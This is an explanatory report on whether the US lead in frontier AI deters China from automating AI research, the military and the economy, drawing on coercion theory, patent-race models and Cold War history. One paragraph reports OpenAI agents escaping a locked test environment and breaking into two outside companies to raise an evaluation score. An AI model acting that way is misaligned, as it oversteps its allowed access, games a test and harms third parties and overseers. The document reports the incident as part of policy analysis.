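# Does the American lead in AI deter China from automating, and how does it shape their rivalry?

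## What is the American lead, and what would it mean for it to deter China?

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The US AI lead is how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Analysts usually express it in months, based on how long ago an American company had a model as good as China's best one now. American companies are much further ahead in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Colin Kahl wrote in Foreign Affairs that they have roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute, while Chinese companies have about ten percent.

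In 2026 Americans began to argue about how this lead affects Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June that the Chinese are willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (quoted in Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*, 2026). Critics reply that a lead of a few months is no basis for policy. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a gap of three to six months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb a new technology. Ariel Levite and Athanasios Platias, in an essay for CFIR, a Greek council on international relations, called the lead "tenuous" and warned Washington not to mistake an advantage in one technology for a strategy. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, wrote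 that Americans had assumed their technological lead over China would last, and that events have not borne this out.

A small lead can still matter for some uses. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that even six days count if a model can find security holes, because the side that has it first can fix its own holes before the other side exploits them. That is plausible for software, which companies can patch within days, but the argument does not apply to weapons, which armies take years to buy and learn to use. The value of a lead therefore depends on what it is used for, and any claim that it deters China needs to specify what it deters China from doing.

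### Three kinds of automation

Usually the answer is some form of automation, a word that covers three rather different activities.

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop where an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to produce about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. He could have built only a fraction of them himself.

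Military automation gives machines jobs that soldiers and commanders now do, from sorting intelligence to opening fire. The Chinese military calls building AI into its forces and command "intelligentization." One example of military automation is the hypothetical naval blockade in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023), in which unmanned craft attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance, without waiting for a human to decide.

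Economic automation means using AI and robots in factories, hospitals and offices. China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, and Beijing's "AI Plus" programme aims to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government services.

A lead in frontier models matters much more for some of these activities than for others. China can install a great many welding robots without the lead, because a welding robot does not need the world's best language model. The lead matters much more in AI research. Frontier companies use their own best models to help build the next ones, as Toner and colleagues found, so whoever has the best models also has the best automated help in improving them.

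### Why AI research automation became the pressing case

This help could compound, with AI building better AI that then builds better AI still, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Participants in the workshop disagreed widely about how likely a runaway version of it is, but broadly agreed that it is possible. Toner and colleagues worry that people would understand less of what the research process was producing and have less time to react. They add that the acceleration could happen in secret inside a company, with few outward signs until the resulting systems began to operate in the world. A rival government would have reason to fear this, because it might see a lead of months in published models and miss a much larger lead in unpublished ones.

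On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported the first wave of signatures in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the number soon passed 1,300. The signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of the riskiest AI development, above all the automation of AI research.

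The signatories asked for mechanisms that governments and companies could use later, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a sympathetic commentary. According to a count he passed on, about ten percent of Anthropic's employees, three percent of OpenAI's and two percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. Those are small shares, but the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter.

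OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who normally favours speed, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

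It is uncertain how close full automation is. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that examined the letter's claims, found real support for the trend. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. However, the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup in overall capabilities in its own tests as of August 2026. There is also some doubt about whether models can do original research. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, described a study in which researchers gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the people who wrote those papers to grade its answers as conference submissions. The agent did the engineering competently, but the graders rejected both submissions, partly because they made no novel contribution. The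 agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, so two failed papers are weak evidence of what models can do at the end of 2026.

The signatories wrote that each company "and country" is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, their lead would shrink, and a lead of months does not allow much delay. The Institute for Progress therefore recommends extending the lead, to give the United States "more time and leverage", and using Washington's AI dialogue with Beijing to draw up joint guidelines. Both recommendations depend on assumptions about how China responds to being behind.

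### Deterrence, compellence, dissuasion and leverage

People who say that the lead "deters" China often mean something else. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, notes that scholars also use their terms inconsistently. An everyday example helps to clarify these terms.

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something by making it expect to lose more than it gains. For example, the owner of a pizzeria might warn the owner of a smaller one on her street that she will halve her prices if he opens on Sundays. Compellence means pressing a rival to do something, or to stop what it is already doing. If he already opens on Sundays, she might halve her prices and tell him they will stay there until he stops. Compellence tends to be harder because the rival has to back down publicly, whereas a rival that was deterred can say it never wanted to act.

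She might not need a threat. If her pizza is so good and cheap that he sees no point in competing for the Sunday trade, that is dissuasion, which means keeping so far ahead that a rival does not try to compete. Or perhaps she owns the car park that his customers use, and offers him spaces on weekdays if he closes on Sundays. Then she has leverage, which is the power to win concessions in a negotiation because the other side needs something you have.

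Bessent's remark fits the last of these best, if it fits any. Compellence typically begins with a demand and a threatened punishment, as the Modern War Institute at West Point explains, and Bessent named neither. He said that being ahead brings the Chinese to the table, which could be true even if China isn't holding back from anything.

The Chinese word usually translated into English as deterrence, *weishe*, also covers compellence, so the translation can mislead. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* (2020), a textbook for senior PLA officers, gives *weishe* two functions, stopping an opponent from doing something and forcing it to do something, both aimed at making the opponent submit. *Weishe* requires strength, the resolve to use it, and a way to communicate both to the opponent. Rice (2025), in *Understanding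 Weishe*, suggests translating the word as deterrence, compellence or coercion according to context. Dean Cheng contrasts *weishe* sharply with the Western usage that goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling, who kept deterrence and compellence separate.

When a Chinese officer writes that the United States practises *weishe* with its technology, he may be accusing it of bullying, which the English translation "deterrence" does not convey. The textbook also treats deterrence by the weaker side as a distinct type, so PLA officers learn that a weaker power can deter a stronger one.

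### What a lead might do, and how to recognise deterrence

Being behind could affect China in at least four ways. It might make China hold back, because Beijing expects some move to do it more harm than good. It might lead China to seek talks, either to learn what the Americans have or to bargain over it. It might spur China to try to catch up, as Levite and Platias expect. They write that even against a formidable American lead, China "will have every incentive to counter it". And it might provoke China to sabotage or attack, if its leaders believed that the lead would soon become permanent and that waiting could only worsen their position.

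These effects can occur together. A government can send diplomats to discuss guardrails in the same month that it invests heavily in chips, and neither activity proves the other insincere. Of the four, only holding back is deterrence. It is also the hardest to observe, because a decision not to do something may leave no trace, while talks produce communiqués and catching up produces models.

The lead therefore deters China only where China refrains from something that it could and otherwise would do, which is a stricter test than everyday usage. A Chinese AI company might run far fewer automated research agents than Anthropic does for several reasons. It may lack the chips. Its managers may think there is more money in software for factories. They may be afraid of losing control of the agents, and would be just as afraid if America had no AI industry. Or the government may have told the company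 to stop because it feared how Washington would respond. The company's behaviour looks the same from outside in each case, but only the last is deterrence by the American lead.

The explanations that don't involve deterrence are plausible. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to make many industries more productive and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people in every area). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different course of Chinese developers to constraints on their industry and to Beijing's policy focus. Neither is deterrence, because the constraints limit what developers can do and the policy focus reflects what Beijing wants.

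So American strength alone does not determine whether China is deterred. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, writes of deterrence in general that Washington can adopt policies meant to deter, but the outcome depends on the Chinese Communist Party's own calculations. Evidence about those calculations has to come from what Chinese officials, officers and companies write and do, and much of it is hard to see. Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed by The Cipher Brief, pointed out that China also operates models it has not made public, so the real gap with the United States could be smaller or larger than it looks.

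### The main events of 2026

- **14 April:** Bessent hails Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is highly adept at finding flaws in software, and puts the US AI lead at three to six months, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026).
- **14 May:** American and Chinese delegations discuss AI guardrails at the Beijing summit, as Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agree there to launch talks on AI between their governments, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).
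- **July:** Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tops an American coding leaderboard, according to the newsletter debatearguments, in *How to Crush the China/US Leadership*. After new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that the lead has seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.
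- **24 September:** Xi visits the White House, with AI security on the agenda, in a meeting that Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, previewed the day before.
- **November:** China hosts the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi meet again.

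## How could being ahead make a rival hold back?

Bessent did not say what Washington would do if China refused to talk, or what China would get for talking. In the classic theory, deterrence requires the rival to know both. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that military planners traditionally study what an enemy can do, whereas deterrence depends on what each side believes the other intends. A lead in AI is a capability, and Beijing can't infer from it when Washington would use it or against what.

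### Threats need assurances

In Schelling's account, a threat is meant to give someone a choice. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes he won't be shot if he stops. If he expects to be shot anyway, he has no reason to stop and some reason to run. Schelling sometimes kept his own children in line with a vague warning that he would get angry. Once one of them pointed out that "Daddy's mad already," the warning became useless.

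A threat has to come with an assurance that it won't be carried out if the rival holds back. Schelling thought people in the West tended to forget this because they dealt mostly with deterrence, where the assurance is implicit. As long as one army stays behind a line and the other holds its fire, the first army sees each day that it isn't attacked when it stays back.

If the United States is merely ahead, it is hard to say what the threat and the assurance would be. The threat might be that it will use its better AI against China, for example to break into Chinese networks or to win a war. The assurance would then have to be that it won't do so if China refrains from something in particular. But America's lead comes with no such condition. American companies build better models to sell them and to beat each other, and they would continue even if China stopped. Bessent himself concluded that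 "we have to stay ahead", whatever China does.

A Chinese official who expects Washington to exploit its lead in any case gains nothing by holding back, and may even decide to hurry. Schelling argued in his work on surprise attack that an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner.

Another difficulty is that China already does AI research and builds AI into its armed forces. Schelling noted that getting an opponent to stop what he is already doing has much in common with compellence. Whoever makes the demand has to set a deadline and say how much must stop. "None at all" is a clear demand for fishing inside a twelve-mile limit, but much less clear for support to insurgents, which Schelling described as complex, ill defined and hard to observe. Automating AI research is more like supporting insurgents than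 fishing. A company can move in many small steps from engineers who use a coding assistant to engineers who supervise hundreds of AI agents, and no step is an obvious place to set a limit.

Deterrence does not require superiority. When the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the West stayed out. Schelling argued that the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, to make Hungary not worth the risk, whether or not it was stronger than the West. By the same reasoning, Washington could deter a particular Chinese use of AI without having the best models, but it would need a credible response whether or not it had them.

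A lead could also make a rival hold back without any threat, if the rival concludes that it cannot win and stops trying. This is called dissuasion, and economists have studied it since the early 1980s in patent races between companies.

### When does a follower give up?

In a patent race, the first company to make an invention gets the patent, and the second gets little or nothing. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that under some conditions any head start is enough to make a company's rival quit.

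In their simplest model, two companies work on the same invention at the same cost. The longer a company has worked on it, the more likely it is to succeed at any given moment. Neither can speed up, so the company that started first stays ahead in experience as long as it keeps working. The prize would cover the cost of one research programme, but if both companies carried on to the end, both would expect to lose money.

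Research loses money early on and becomes worthwhile as experience accumulates. The leader is the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even if the follower continues. From then on the leader will never quit, so the follower, which would still expect a loss, has to. The follower can foresee this at the start. Since the early period costs more than it is likely to bring in, the follower quits at once rather than pay for research it would later abandon. Discovery is partly a matter of luck, so the follower might have won, but in the model even a follower with nearly as good a chance as the leader drops out unless it can hope to become the favourite.

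This result doesn't hold when the follower can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and his co-authors showed two ways that can happen. In one, research comes in stages, such as a preliminary invention followed by development. A follower that gets lucky with the preliminary invention takes the lead, and the old leader may then quit. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower might drop out immediately, stay for a limited time, or stay until someone wins.

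Progress may also be partly hidden. Suppose that companies can move one or two steps in each period, that two steps cost more than twice as much as one, and that each company learns of its rival's move only afterwards. A follower one step behind can then take two steps and draw level before the leader can respond. Always taking one step would be risky for the leader, but always taking two would waste money. Both companies therefore choose at random, the leader between one step and two, and the follower between two steps and quitting. A follower two steps behind can't draw level in one period, so it drops out. If the companies are level and close enough to the end, both take two steps.

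In this model, whether a follower competes therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap and the delay in observing it. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that halving the delay halves the largest gap at which a follower will still compete. A bigger prize makes close rivals compete harder and for longer, but a follower two steps behind still won't compete.

A company or government can also reduce its effort without quitting. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), described a similar pattern in a race won, like a tug-of-war, by the first side to get a certain number of stages ahead. Once one side leads, both ease off markedly, but neither stops until the race is over, even though the leader will very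 probably win.

In Vickers's thesis, the lead needed to discourage a rival depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research, so the lead can't be judged in months alone. Six months might be enough to discourage a rival with little interest in the prize, but not a determined one. Vickers also found that a side has a strategic advantage when it mainly wants to keep the other from winning. If Beijing cares less about having the best AI than about preventing American dominance, it may be harder to discourage than a company that only wants a patent.

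In laboratory experiments, falling behind has discouraged people less than the theory predicts. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, found only limited support for Harris and Vickers's model. Leaders did not invest more than close followers, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. In a more recent experiment, Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that average effort was highest when players were tied. The experiments therefore give some support to the idea that close rivals try hard, but less to the idea that a lead makes the follower give up. However, the players were competing for small sums, and a government has more to lose and more advisers.

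### Laggards and close rivals in British industry

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied 311 firms on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted each firm's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by profit margins, treating industries with thin margins as highly competitive.

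Patenting rose with competition up to about the level in the median industry and then fell, forming an upside-down U. Innovation can itself affect competition, so the economists also looked at changes in competition caused by policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market, and found the same pattern.

This curve relates innovation to the strength of competition, and it does not show that any particular gap between rivals is best for innovation. Aghion and his co-authors use the gap to explain the curve. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a firm with better technology than its rival earns 100 and the laggard earns nothing. If competition is gentle, two firms with equal technology might each earn 50, so a laggard gains 50 by catching up and a firm gains 50 by pulling ahead of an equal. If competition is fierce, two equal firms undercut each other until each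 earns perhaps 10. Catching up then brings in only 10, so the laggard has little reason to try, while pulling ahead brings in 90, so equal firms try very hard to get ahead of each other.

Fierce competition also shortens the time that firms stay level, because both work hard to get ahead. Laggards are slow to catch up, so industries spend more time with one firm in front and a discouraged one behind it. As competition grows, the laggards' lost effort eventually outweighs the extra effort of equal rivals. The data fit this account. Technological gaps were wider in more competitive industries, and at any given level of competition, industries with closely matched firms produced more patents.

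For the United States and China, much depends on what China would gain by catching up. If two equally good AI industries would drive down each other's prices, catching up would be worth little, and an American lead might discourage Chinese companies from spending heavily to do it. But parity might also protect China from American pressure, which would make catching up valuable even if China never got ahead. A government that fears a rival's weapons also has fewer alternatives than the British firms, which could put their money into another product.

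### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and don't estimate anything about the United States or China. Winning a race is worth 100 to the follower, and taking part costs 10. Its chance of winning is *p*, which gets smaller as the leader gets further ahead. Let *L* be what the follower loses if it races and comes second, and *S* what it loses if it stands aside while the leader wins. It should race when

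$$100p - L(1-p) - 10 > -S$$

| Situation | Loss from racing and coming second (*L*) | Loss from standing aside (*S*) | The follower races when *p* exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losing costs nothing | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Losing hurts the same either way | 50 | 50 | about 6.7% |
| Second place is useful | 30 | 50 | no minimum: it races at any *p* |
| The leader punishes racing | 70 | 50 | about 17.6% |
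| The leader punishes racing and rewards restraint | 70 | 20 | about 35% |

A company that stays out of a patent race is about as well off as before, so it needs at least a ten percent chance of winning to make the effort worthwhile. If the follower loses 50 when the leader wins, whether or not it raced, the minimum falls to about 6.7 percent, because winning also spares it that loss. The minimum keeps falling as the loss grows, reaching one percent at a loss of 900.

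When second place is useful, no lead, however large, would persuade the follower to stop racing. Even with no chance of winning, it loses only 40 by racing (30 for coming second and 10 for the effort), compared with 50 for standing aside. A lead therefore deters only where a country that races and loses ends up hardly better off than one that never raced. Even then, the lead has to push the follower's chance of winning below the minimum that makes racing worthwhile, which may be very low.

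The cases with punishment and reward match Schelling's two conditions. A threat against those who race makes coming second worse, and an assurance to those who hold back makes standing aside less bad. In this example, adding the assurance doubles the chance of winning that the follower needs. Being ahead affects only *p*, not how bad either outcome is.

### Races that could end in disaster

In these models the worst outcome is that the other side wins. AI researchers and economists have also modelled races in which haste can bring disaster on everyone. An early example is "Racing to the Precipice" (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its set-up. Each developer has a capability, meaning how fast it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions. The model draws these capabilities at random, and each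 developer then makes a single decision about how much safety to give up for speed. Cutting safety improves a developer's chance of winning, but it encourages the others to cut theirs too. The 2016 paper considers cases in which developers know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

If everyone's capability is known, a developer that is far ahead can sacrifice some speed for safety and still win, while one that is barely ahead cannot. A wide gap does not make the follower careful, however, because the follower can win only by cutting corners.

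Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety when those capabilities are unequal. A related model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe combines features of a patent race and an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that the model finds particular danger when competitors are closely matched. The model also implies that spending on safety can raise the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

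A narrow gap seems to be bad for safety, but there is also evidence that being behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and unsafe development was faster and offered a chance to catch up. Those who were behind were more likely to choose it. Participants also reacted to their opponent's previous choices. The game was idealised and had no national stakes, but it is some evidence against the idea that falling behind makes people hold back.

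*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence and finds that countries race however large the shared catastrophe would be. According to the paper, safety work slows a country down, and a country that sees coming second as infinitely bad will give up any amount of safety to avoid it. This is an extreme version of the worked example, in which the minimum chance of winning falls towards zero as losing becomes worse. The result depends on leaders regarding a rival's victory as no better than the catastrophe, and some may not.

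Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, later returned to the subject and reached more hopeful results for some cases. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each push a technology forward until they decide to stop for good. Every advance at the frontier adds to the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. If the risk is small compared with the profits, each firm carries on whatever the other does. If it is large, each wants to stop provided that the other stops too, so the firms face a coordination problem.

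Whether the firms coordinate depends on how soon each notices that the other has stopped, and on how confident it is that the other is rational. If they notice too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. The same happens if their confidence is low enough, however quickly they notice. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but suggested the model may also apply to the United States and China.

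In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm can speed up, slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster is possible only while the most advanced technology is ahead of safety research. Each firm's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's. Whether the firms race or pace themselves depends on how dangerous racing is.

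In one numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If the danger, measured as the rate of disaster per unit of time, is below 0.5, two level firms cannot keep pacing forever, because each would gain by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can last, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 1, it is no longer stable for both firms to race all the time, because a leader would gain by pausing for a while.

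Fudenberg and Koh set the danger in this example at 0.9, a level at which either outcome is possible, and gave one firm a small lead. If the rival never slows down, a leader that slows until the rival catches up ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had kept racing. Although this loss is small, the leader won't slow down unless it expects the rival to do so later.

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader slows down and waits for it. Only the most advanced technology creates danger in this model, so the follower can catch up without adding any. The lead therefore makes the leader hold back, and the follower slows down only once the two are level. If safety research is too far behind, the leader doesn't wait and races on to keep its lead.

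This result is close to the opposite of what Washington would hope for, but it depends on the assumption that a follower adds no danger of its own. If a Chinese company cut corners to catch up and lost control of a system less advanced than America's best, the damage could still be severe. Safety would then also depend on the follower holding back, and nothing in the model would make it do so.

### Which of these assumptions fit AI?

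AI companies use models internally before they release them, so rivals see each other's progress only after a delay. In the 1983 model, that delay keeps close followers in the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it also makes mutual restraint harder, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, mutual restraint breaks down if the delay exceeds a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, a group that tests frontier models, could shorten the delay by tracking research inside the companies.

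Secrecy weakens both routes to restraint. A follower that can't see how far behind it is may not know that it has lost, and one that can't see the leader pause has no reason to pause as well. But more openness doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, when trust is moderate, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, and stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

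Copying AI is also much cheaper than inventing it. Chinese companies can read published research and train their models on the outputs of American ones. In the model of Aghion and his co-authors, a laggard may similarly catch up even if it spends nothing, and it can always copy the leader's previous technology, so the leader never gets more than one step ahead. A leader who can't extend its lead has no reason to innovate, which doesn't fit AI, because American companies keep innovating. But the model's treatment of copying is more realistic for AI than that of the simplest patent race, where experience stays with the company that acquired it and the gap never closes.

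A model some months behind the best can still help to run a factory or a hospital, so a country benefits from building one even if it never takes the lead. For economic automation, then, China's position looks like the case in the worked example where the follower races at any *p*. Military automation is less clear-cut. An army with the second-best AI is better off than an army with none, but that might not matter much if it loses a war because its opponent's AI is better.

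A lead is most likely to discourage China from competing in the automation of AI research. If AI systems speed up building their successors, the leader's experience makes it faster, as in the simplest patent race, and a follower may be unable to catch up. First place might also be worth far more than second. But losing would be more frightening here than in other areas of automation, and progress is easier to hide, and both give a follower reasons to keep going.

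The theory of the discouraged follower also assumes that the race cannot be profitable for both competitors. Fudenberg and colleagues noted that if both companies could expect to profit from continuing to the end, each would continue whatever the other did, however far behind it was. American and Chinese investors and governments expect enormous returns from AI, so that assumption probably does not hold for most of the industry.

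America's advantage in compute could do more to make a rival hold back than its advantage in models, because a shortage of chips makes racing more expensive. In the worked example, a follower for whom second place is useful races whatever its odds when the cost of racing is 10. If the cost rises to 30, it races only if its chance of winning is at least 7.7 percent.

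## What happened when one power led in earlier technologies?

In some race models, a follower that falls far enough behind gives up. Governments have often been far behind, and five episodes show how they reacted. The United States led in four and the Soviet Union in one.

| The lead | Leader | What the follower did | Time to catch up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | United States | Crash programme | Four years |
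| First satellite, 1957 | Soviet Union | New agencies, money for science, more missiles | Four months to orbit a satellite |
| Electronics, 1970s and 1980s | United States | Copying, then arms control and reform | Never |
| High-technology conventional forces, 1991 | United States | Long military build-up | About 20 years near China's coast, not yet worldwide |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | United States | National AI plan, more military research | About a year in Go, not yet in frontier models |

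### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its leaders expected this to make Stalin easier to deal with. Before the first bomb was dropped, Secretary of State James Byrnes was inclined to tell Stalin nothing about it, according to a book extract published by Macmillan. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, disagreed, and in September 1945 he warned President Truman that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only deepen Soviet distrust.

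Stalin knew about the American atomic bomb project from his spies, including one inside it. But he and his secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, did not respond with a full-scale programme until after Hiroshima, as Carnegie Corporation (1995) recounts. *Stalin and the bomb*, by the historian David Holloway, explains that the bombing showed that an atomic bomb could be built. It also gave Stalin a motive to build one. In American Experience's interview *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway said that the Soviet leadership believed the attack was directed against them.

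Americans badly misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In 1945, many soldiers and politicians in the West thought a Soviet bomb was many years away, according to The New York Review of Books. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, suggested it might take twenty years. Documents at the National Security Archive show that in 1948 and 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 possible. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly four years before the probable date and ten months before the possible one. The CIA was wrong partly because of Soviet secrecy and partly because its analysts had treated the nuclear question as marginal.

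Espionage helped the Soviet Union catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy. Holloway estimated that without spying the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, so espionage saved perhaps two or three years. Even without it, the American monopoly would probably have ended before the CIA's most probable date. The Soviet program was held back more by a shortage of uranium, which spying could not fix.

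In 1946 Washington offered to give up its nuclear monopoly under the Baruch Plan, which would have put uranium and all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Moscow refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviewed, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect rivals to see any AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage the same way.

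The monopoly may still have helped to deter a Soviet attack, although it also hastened the Soviet bomb. Holloway concluded that it made Stalin more careful about using force, because he feared a war, but also less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak.

### Sputnik, 1957

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, using a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hoped the West would now treat his country as an equal or better. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, though he had very few.

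Americans could follow Sputnik across the night sky and hear its radio signal. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* describes the panic over a perceived technology gap, which President Eisenhower argued in 1958 would put America's leadership and security at risk if it persisted. Congress created NASA that year and spent heavily on mathematics and science teaching. TVO recounts that the first American satellite reached orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik, and that Americans walked on the Moon twelve years after Sputnik.

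The Soviet Union did lead in heavy rockets, but its lead was much smaller than Americans feared. By 1961 the United States was clearly ahead in long-range missiles, and it went on to build a thousand new Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev's boasts had helped to frighten a richer rival into a buildup that left him worse off. A leading power that exaggerates its advantage, or lets others exaggerate it, risks the same result.

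The Soviet Union gave up the race to the Moon. It had a secret programme to land a cosmonaut there, but its giant rocket failed on all four test flights, and after the American landing, landing second would have brought little prestige. Moscow cancelled the rocket in 1974, turned to space stations and for years denied having raced at all. This is close to what the patent-race models predict, because the prize for being first could be won only once and the loser could safely do without it. In the missile race, by contrast, neither side stopped building, because a country still wanted missiles even if its rival's were better.

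### Soviet electronics and the Strategic Defense Initiative

The best evidence that a technological lead can help a country win concessions from a rival comes from the last decade of the Cold War. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers. Its factories began producing the copies in the early 1970s, after IBM had released the next generation. The KGB later stole a great deal of Western technology, but the gap in computers and microchips remained wide.

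Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, argued in a 1984 interview with the army newspaper *Red Star* that precise long-range weapons and electronic control systems were making conventional arms almost as destructive as nuclear ones. The American journalist Leslie Gelb recalled in the *New York Times* in 1992 that Ogarkov had been blunter in private. Ogarkov told him that Soviet offices lacked computers that American children played with, and that the Soviet Union would never catch up in modern arms "until we have an economic revolution". He wondered whether that was possible without a political revolution.

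Ogarkov wanted to keep competing. He pressed for more investment in the new weapons, and the leadership removed him from his post in September 1984. So the lag he saw was a reason for concessions only to politicians with other priorities.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a partly space-based shield against nuclear missiles. He presented it as a way to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and some of his advisers also saw it as a bargaining chip. Soviet leaders protested loudly. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they parted without an agreement.

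Historians disagree about what SDI achieved. John Lewis Gaddis, in *The Cold War* (2005), argued that it exploited Soviet backwardness in computing, where Soviet leaders knew they couldn't keep up. Gorbachev's remarks before Reykjavik lend this some support. He told colleagues that without an agreement, the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race beyond its capabilities and would lose it. He also accepted lopsided terms in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

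Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet documents for *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), concluded instead that SDI mainly complicated arms control. The sequence of events supports him, since the 1987 treaty became possible only after Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits to SDI. Podvig also found that Soviet experts soon decided they did not need a shield of their own, because better missiles and anti-satellite weapons could defeat the American one at much lower cost. SDI did, however, give the Soviet arms industry an argument for more projects.

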